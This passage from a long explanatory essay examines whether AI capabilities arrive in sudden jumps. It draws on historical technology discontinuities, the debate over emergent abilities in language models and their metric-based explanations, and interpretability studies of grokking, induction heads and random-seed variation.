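| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Long range requires high speed |
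| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | New class of materials |

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a jump, and it had several causes. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from around 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy that is far denser than chemical energy. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so there was no weak version to build up from. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

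The transatlantic flight is closer to Bostrom's scenario, with range as the missing piece. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. Aircraft kept getting faster while they still lacked the range, and when they could finally make the crossing, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. All the earlier gains in speed therefore appeared at once in the record of transatlantic crossings. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft separately could have seen the jump coming, and Grace makes the same point about missiles.

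### A base rate for AI

In the study, clear jumps of a century or more occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, but they made up about 14% of all progress. If a metric rises from 0 to 100 over a thousand years and covers 14 of those points in a single jump, the chance that the jump falls in any particular year is 0.1%, while the chance that the metric passes a particular level, such as 60, during the jump is 14%. The 14% figure, about one in seven, is therefore the relevant one for whether AI will pass the human level in a jump. It is probably too high as a general rate, because AI Impacts selected trends that it suspected of jumping.

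Large jumps were much more common in some kinds of metric than in others. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 11 had a jump of a century or more. Six measured something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none had a jump that large. That fits Christiano's claim that the quantities people care about most improve steadily, although six trends is a small sample. If AGI means economic usefulness, one in seven may be too high an estimate. If it means parity with people in every ability, the definition sets a threshold, like the range needed to cross the Atlantic, and progress on most abilities could go unnoticed while the weakest still falls short.

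Jumps measured in years are also hard to compare across fields that move at different speeds. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines more hardware with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an insight equivalent to a thousandfold increase in effective compute would be a three-year jump. AI Impacts would not call that substantial, since its threshold is ten years, which corresponds to a factor of ten billion. AI could therefore change in ways that seem sudden to everyone involved without departing from the historical pattern.

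Another reason Ngo distrusts the comparison is that few of the technologies in the study depended on a resource that was getting exponentially cheaper, as AI depends on compute. If insights and compute can replace each other, growing compute will keep progress steady between insights. If each makes the other more valuable, an insight will have a larger effect if it comes later. He suspects that AI has moved from the first situation towards the second. That would strengthen Bostrom's argument, because the longer programmers took to find the missing insight, the more compute they would have when they found it.

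Jumps in the historical trends also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace found sharp changes in rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, progress may not return to its earlier rate after a jump.

### The record from 2020 to 2026

Christiano's view implied that AI systems well short of AGI would become steadily more useful and earn money during these years. In 2021 he added that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been nearly as profitable in the years just before. Yudkowsky made fewer predictions about the near term. He expected the world economy to grow at about its usual rate until AGI arrived, and he allowed that systems with broad but shallow abilities might come first. Christiano complained that evidence from ordinary AI progress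 could therefore count against his own view but mostly not against Yudkowsky's.

The usefulness of language models long before AGI favours Christiano's view, as does the way they have become more efficient. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year or faster, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The efficiency trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the compute needed to repeat what AI could already do, and an insight that made something new possible might barely affect it.

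Yudkowsky has a stronger case against Hanson than against Christiano. Language models acquired a wide range of skills from a fairly simple design and a lot of compute, without the many specialized components that Hanson had expected. Yudkowsky said that he, too, was surprised by how little complexity this took. He also concluded that AI might remain for a while at levels that are interesting but not superintelligent, which brings him closer to Christiano's view.

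Growth in world output so far is consistent with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. Output has not doubled in four years, but Christiano expects that only as very powerful AI approaches, and Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until it arrives. Large gains by individual models between 2020 and 2026 also don't show which view is right, unless those gains came from a new insight rather than more compute.

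Long-term memory, the ability GPT-5 lacked, would be a better test. If Christiano is right, each imperfect substitute, such as an external store of notes, should make models somewhat more useful, and a proper solution should add only a little more. In Bostrom's scenario, the substitutes would help little, and the first model that could keep learning as people do would be far ahead of any earlier model.

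## Do abilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

Some jumps seem to need only more compute, not new insight. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing, while larger models of much the same design did clearly better. The paper calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

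By that definition, an ability that grew slowly would also count as emergent. The paper's charts made abilities seem to appear suddenly because scores stay near chance while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, and then climb steeply.

### The evidence in 2022

Most of the charts come from few-shot prompting, in which the user shows a model a few worked examples before the real question, without further training. The main cases cover the model families GPT-3 (OpenAI), LaMDA and PaLM (Google), and Gopher and Chinchilla (DeepMind). For three tasks, the table shows the model at which scores rose above chance and how much more compute it took to train than the next smaller model in its family.

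| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute (operations) | Compute relative to next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and similar sums | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 times |
| The same | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| The same | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |
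| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not reliably beat chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or the way they had trained it was the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of network. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance without such a change in design. Extrapolating from the earlier flat scores would have given the wrong prediction, and the developers' explanation for those scores was also wrong.

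The last column of the table makes some of the other jumps less impressive. DeepMind had no Gopher model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold gap in compute, so a steady rise in the score would look the same on the chart as a sudden one. GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because compute only about doubled.

Wei and colleagues also stress that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ operations.

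### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

The best-known challenge came a year later. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose that the model gets each token right with probability *p*, that the answer has *k* tokens, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*^*k*, while the average number of wrong tokens is *k*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens:

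| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but only raises the score to 11%, while going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another one and a half and adds 49 points. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-part system whose ability was *q*^10, but here the multiplication comes from how the answers are marked and does not necessarily reflect how the model works.

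The paper links *p*, the probability of getting a token right, to model size through a scaling law, *L* = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *L* is the loss per token, *N* the number of parameters, *c* a constant and α a negative exponent. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so *p* = e^(−*L*) and the chance of getting all *k* tokens of an answer right is e^(−*kL*). Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 0.8 for the smallest of five models and halves with each tenfold increase in parameters. The five models would then score 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61% on ten-token answers, and 45%, 67%, 82%, 90% and 95% on one-token answers.

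Errors in real answers are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. If a model tended to get an answer either entirely right or entirely wrong, its score would be closer to *p* than to *p*^*k* and would rise less steeply.

A pass mark can have a similar effect even when the answer is a single token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous score on a task but the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. For example, scores might follow a bell curve whose average rises by one standard deviation with each tenfold increase in compute. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the first model's average, four of these equal improvements raise the pass rate from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and then 84%.

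Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a *p* of 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so on a test with 100 questions it has roughly a 90% chance of scoring zero and looking unable to do the task. On 5,000 questions it would get about five right, enough for a researcher to begin to see that it was better than a model that got none.

### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two examples. When the researchers counted only exact answers, the skill seemed to appear abruptly for answers of four or five digits. They also scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to get the right answer.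 By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

The outputs were the same, so the difference came entirely from the scoring. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave exactly right answers more often than chance. Four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, but exact-match scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

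The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported emergent abilities came. They used a score that is high when one step between neighbouring model sizes accounts for most of the total improvement. At most five of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed signs of emergence on this score. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

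The strength of the 92% figure as evidence depends on how common these two metrics are. If most tasks are scored with them, most of the jumps would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. More direct evidence comes from the LaMDA models, whose outputs could be re-scored. On the multiple-choice tasks the researchers examined, LaMDA's abrupt gains disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

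BIG-Bench also offers many opportunities to find a jump by luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, a researcher can look through nearly 90,000 combinations. (The paper puts the number at about a million, but its own figures multiply to 88,000.)

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted the share of pictures with an error below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Another family of networks got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters, but its progress looked abrupt when a network had to classify several in a row without a mistake. These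 experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for this work. In the paper, they claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they allow that language models may have real ones. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

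### Does partial credit measure the ability?

Wei replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). An accountant, for example, can't use a sum that has only most of its digits right. Koyejo argues that 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34, and that a test that scores both as zero discards information about how close the model is to the right answer.

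Both points are right, but edit distance is an odd measure of closeness. If each digit is a token, the answer 978 is also one token away from the correct 378, although it is off by 600. Smooth improvement in edit distance shows that the model is getting more digits right, but not that its answers are becoming more useful. For many purposes, answers aren't useful until they are nearly always exact, so usefulness can jump even if the model's underlying skill grows evenly.

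Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of metric in 2022. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already improving among the smaller models, whose scores were near chance. The two papers agree on this point. But Wei and colleagues also found jumps with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. They concluded that all-or-nothing marking could not fully explain the jumps.

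Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that a metric can give partial credit and still turn steady improvement into a jump in the score. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. In their simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, rise steeply even when the error rate per token changes only slightly.

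Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still contains jumps on single-step tasks and on continuous metrics. Most single-step tasks are multiple-choice questions. When the answer is one token long, *p*^*k* equals *p*, so compounding across tokens cannot explain a jump.

### Multiple-choice questions

A model can assign a higher probability to the right answer on a multiple-choice question without scoring any better, because the score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer. The model answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but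 incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option.

They measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks by calculating how closely the models' results on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared this probability with those of the other listed options. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

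These fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was competing with the right answer. The Brier score did not restore the lost relationship either, because it also depends on the wrong options. Switching to the Brier score made the jumps disappear in the earlier LaMDA result, but a continuous metric can still be hard to predict from compute.

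Wei and colleagues had seen a related pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at a certain scale, where accuracy rose substantially. Measuring only the probability of the right answer would not have revealed the separation.

### Thresholds in loss

Another reply is that abilities do appear at a threshold, but the threshold is in a model's loss rather than its size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks, and tested three of the larger ones at many points during training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small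 and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less.

On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The shared threshold is surprising because the tasks differ in language, subject and form of answer.

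Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower loss. In their formula, a model's performance above chance is zero when its loss *L* is above a threshold η. Below η, it is *f*(*L*), which rises as the loss falls. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on model size, so the loss threshold appears as a size threshold. With more text, a smaller model can reach the same loss threshold. They note that the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

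They also checked whether the metric was responsible. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the model gave to the right answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this didn't show the model had learned anything about the questions. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5 on four-option questions. If it gives all four options 0.25 instead, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Only scores below 0.75, the chance level, show that it has learned something. They suspect that most of the smooth improvement by LaMDA that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reported was improvement toward the chance level, and that only the largest model did better than chance, but this depends on a guess about how the earlier paper scaled its Brier scores.

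The comparison between MMLU and a reading test called RACE is stronger evidence. Du and colleagues scored both multiple-choice tests in the same way, but RACE scores improved from the beginning, so the scoring rule alone cannot explain why MMLU scores stayed flat. They think the difference arises because MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge at the level of school, college or professional exams.

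The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems. The study scored these only by exact match, so compounding errors could explain at least part of the flat stretch. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to this training text and tokenizer, so it can't be applied to other models.

Even where the threshold is real, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues had results from many points during training, so they could see what happened in the range that DeepMind had skipped between its small and large Gopher models. On MMLU, scores in that range were flat at first and then rose gradually.

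### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal states of models during training. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

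Researchers can test whether a jump is an artefact of exact-match scoring by using a continuous measure instead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which is high if the model gets even one token badly wrong but has no pass/fail threshold. Models that learned addition with different random seeds still fell into distinct groups on this measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Neither result shows that abilities jump as models get larger, since comparing model sizes is different from comparing random seeds or points in one training run.

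Another explanation is that jumps on many different tasks reflect a single skill. Wei and colleagues tested most abilities by giving the model examples in the prompt, so a model that got better at learning from examples would improve on many unrelated tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to this skill combined with memory and knowledge of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing such claims by removing the examples, varying the prompts and separating easy questions from hard ones, as well as changing the metric.

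Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers call an ability emergent if developers did not train the model for it, a definition that does not require a sudden jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly on a yes-or-no metric but grows continuously on a finer one. The answer depends on the definition rather than the data, because both descriptions are correct.

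### Smooth in hindsight

A forecaster needs to know, before larger models exist, which metric will improve smoothly. Researchers found such a metric for arithmetic, but they already had the larger models when they searched for it, so the finding does not show that anyone could have identified it in advance. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised this objection in Quanta Magazine. The 2023 paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in her view the abilities remain unpredictable.

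A forecaster would have had a good chance of predicting the improvement in arithmetic, because the length of the answer is known and small models can be used to measure how *p* changes with size. Someone who expected *p* to rise from 0.8 to 0.95 could have calculated that the share of ten-token answers that were exactly right would rise from 11% to 60%. No such calculation was possible for Word in Context, because the answer is yes or no and GPT-3's scores showed no sign of progress. Wei and colleagues saw the loss on six tasks improve before the scores did, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

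Smooth curves, like jumps, can appear by luck. With about 40 metrics to choose from, a researcher who looks back at an ability that appeared suddenly has a fair chance of finding one on which the ability grew steadily. The steady growth would be evidence that the ability was predictable only if there had been a reason to choose that metric in advance.

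## What changes inside a network when an ability appears abruptly?

A score can jump or climb smoothly depending on the metric, so researchers have also looked inside networks to track how the parts that produce an ability change during training. Most of this research uses networks small enough to analyze in detail, and most of it concerns jumps during training rather than jumps between models of different sizes.

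### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described small transformers trained on arithmetic. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After much more training, they abruptly began to get the new examples right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such network calculates its answers. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for most of the first 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100%.

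The finished network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, like adding hours on a clock face. For inputs *a* and *b* and each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is right. With *k* = 14, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up cosines with five different values of *k*. If they had equal weight, the same wrong answer would score 1.4 and the right one 5.

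Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network had relied on them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 epochs it only memorized answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the circuit, the set of connected parts that does the rotation, while its loss on the test pairs hardly changed. The test score leapt only after that, as the network got rid of the answers it had memorized. This happened because of weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the parameters, and the circuit solves the task with smaller parameters than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar technique, the networks did not grok.

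The jump in accuracy was real, but the mechanism behind it had formed gradually over the preceding 8,000 epochs. Nobody could have used that gradual change to predict the jump, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. They also had no theory of when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive measures of internal progress from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

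The length of the plateau also depends on the training data. Nanda and colleagues' networks improved on practice and test pairs at the same time when they had enough examples. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compares transformers that learned to combine separate facts. Those trained on few worked combinations grokked after long training, while those trained on many learned quickly, but both ended up with the same reasoning path. A long plateau may therefore mean that the data contained few useful examples, not that the skill was hard to represent.

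### Induction heads

Grokking happens after the training loss has settled, but abrupt learning in language models can also appear as a sudden drop in the training loss. The best-known case is the formation of induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked to a model's ability to learn from the text in its context.

An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects, for each token, which earlier tokens to take information from. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reaches "Ada" again. A head in an early layer has attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries a record of "Ada". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for a token with a record of "Ada", finds "Lovelace", and copies it as the prediction. This copying requires both heads, because the later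 one searches for the records that the early one makes. It is a two-part version of the dependence that Goertzel and Wigmore imagined among ten components.

Such dependence can make learning abrupt even if each part grows steadily. Suppose performance is the product of two parts, *x* and *y*, which both start at 0.01. Training changes each part in proportion to how much the change would improve performance, and that improvement is proportional to the size of the other part. If every step adds 1% of *y* to *x* and 1% of *x* to *y*, performance is about 1% halfway through training, after 231 steps. It reaches 25% after 393 steps and 100% after 463, so about three-quarters of the total comes in the last 70 steps.

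Olsson and colleagues checked whether something outside the network had caused the change. It did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it happened in the same way when they trained some small models on different text. The models also got worse at predicting the word after a repeated word when it differed from the word that followed the first time, as one would expect of a mechanism that copies.

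Smaller experiments tie the drop in loss to the circuit more directly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal transformer to 19 adjustable quantities. Three of them grew large during training, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head still formed, slightly sooner. In a labelling task in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), networks first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, then suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy as the circuit formed. They had already improved before that jump, since guessing between two labels is more accurate than guessing among all five in the task.

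### Small jumps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of how a model's overall loss can fall so smoothly if it learns some skills this abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, they propose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most often used skills first. They also assume that frequency of use follows a power law, in which the *k*-th most common skill is useful on a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned *n* skills, its loss above the lowest achievable level is then roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α.

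As a toy example, let α be 1, and suppose the model's loss on a piece of text is 0 if the model has the skill the text requires and 1 if it doesn't. There are infinitely many skills, but most text requires one of the first few.

| Skills learned | Share of text that uses the newest skill | Average loss | Score on a test of the fourth skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 0.39 | 0% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 0.24 | 0% |
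| 3 | 6.8% | 0.17 | 0% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.13 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.11 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.03 | 100% |

Learning the fourth skill raises the score on that skill's own test from 0% to 100% but lowers the average loss by only 0.04. Later skills lower it even less, so the loss looks smoother the more skills a model has. Scores on a test that draws on many skills, each worth a few points, would also rise smoothly. But scores on a test that needs the second, fourth and tenth skills at once would stay at zero until the model had learned the tenth.

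The theory also offers a way to forecast when a model will learn a skill. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn any skill, it will learn the fourth after about 26,000 pieces of text and the tenth after about 164,000. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help in the training text, but a forecaster would need to know which skills make up the ability.

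Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the total loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the problem to have the structure the theory assumes.

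The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers examined Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary). On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved gradually over several sizes. They interpret this gradual improvement as several skills contributing to one prediction. A process with no separate skills would produce the same pattern, and they concede that this might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

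"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08 from the loss curve. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

### Same size, different outcome

In the toy example, a model's size determines which skills it has, but real training also involves chance. A random seed sets the initial values of a network's parameters and can set the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each model size, varying only the seed within a size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group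 that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

The share of networks that succeeded and the average accuracy both rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where a successful group abruptly appeared. Networks with fewer layers never managed the longer sums. Most networks succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher who trained only one network of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

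In a similar experiment on English grammar, networks had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so "The dog that can't swim can run" becomes "Can the dog that can't swim run?" The practice questions also fitted a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Of 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong one. The jump between the two groups therefore reflected which rule a network had learned, rather than whether it had learned one.

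The largest models in the study were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers randomized only the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, 80 copies of the smaller model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, so most of the difference between the groups comes from following the format rather than knowing the subjects. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better.

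*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports the same all-or-nothing outcome for logical rules. With some random seeds, the model fully solved cases withheld from training, while with others it failed completely.

This means a chart with one model per size can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success rises evenly over five sizes.

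| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The last column seems to show an ability that arrives at the third size. With one run per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump like this somewhere, but chance determines where, and the jump is about as likely to appear at the fourth size as at the third. In most of the remaining cases, the score rises and then falls.

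The average is smooth, but it is also misleading, because no model scores 45%. A developer who trains one model of the third size will get either 90% or zero. The average can even fall while successful runs improve. When Zhao and colleagues widened networks that had learned to count, the successful runs kept getting better, but fewer runs succeeded, so average accuracy dropped before it recovered. A forecaster needs to know both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. Estimating a small chance takes many runs. If one run in ten succeeds, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

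### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, offer an explanation for this variation. They studied ten seeds each of the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which the developers had saved at 154 points during training. The tasks included repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence referred to.

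Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In an individual model, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, some attention heads began to attend to the relevant words. For most of the 143,000 training steps, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that looks instantaneous could have taken several hundred steps.

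To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers took the last copy of a model that failed a task and the first copy that succeeded. They ran the earlier copy with attention patterns from up to 16 of the later copy's heads, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy could already do most of the task when its heads attended to the right words.

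An artificial task suggests why these patterns are hard to learn gradually. A network has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 16, is odd or even. The third bit can always reverse the answer suggested by the other two, so finding only part of the pattern does little to improve the network's answers. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and Baherwani and colleagues found the task hardest when about half of the bits mattered. When they biased the network's attention towards the right bits, the plateau disappeared and the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

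Most language tasks differ from this one because a partly correct guess about which words matter often improves the prediction. The Pythia results also come from single prompts. Different prompts for the same task could become solvable at different times, which would make the average score on a benchmark with many questions rise more gradually.

### Claims of phase transitions

Several of these studies call an abrupt change a phase transition. In physics, the term describes changes such as water turning to vapour, where a property like density shifts sharply when temperature crosses a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, applies the term to a change in a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. At one point in training, the model's output shifted from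 fragments to real words and several statistics about its words changed together, but the change was not apparent in the loss.

One small model is weak evidence for what they call a general feature of language model training. A word counts as correct only if every letter fits, so the result may also be partly due to all-or-nothing scoring, as in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored. The loss showed no sudden change, which fits this explanation. To rule it out, they would need to train several models and find an abrupt change in a quantity that does not depend on whole words.

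The term has a firmer basis in the study of grokking. Hong and Hong cite Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's mathematical model of a two-layer network, in which a memorizing state and a generalizing state exchange stability, much as liquid and vapour do. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against calling every late improvement grokking. It recommends reporting the loss, the size of the parameters and measures of the circuit alongside accuracy, since these can reveal slow progress when learning seems to have stalled.

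### Warning signs and larger models

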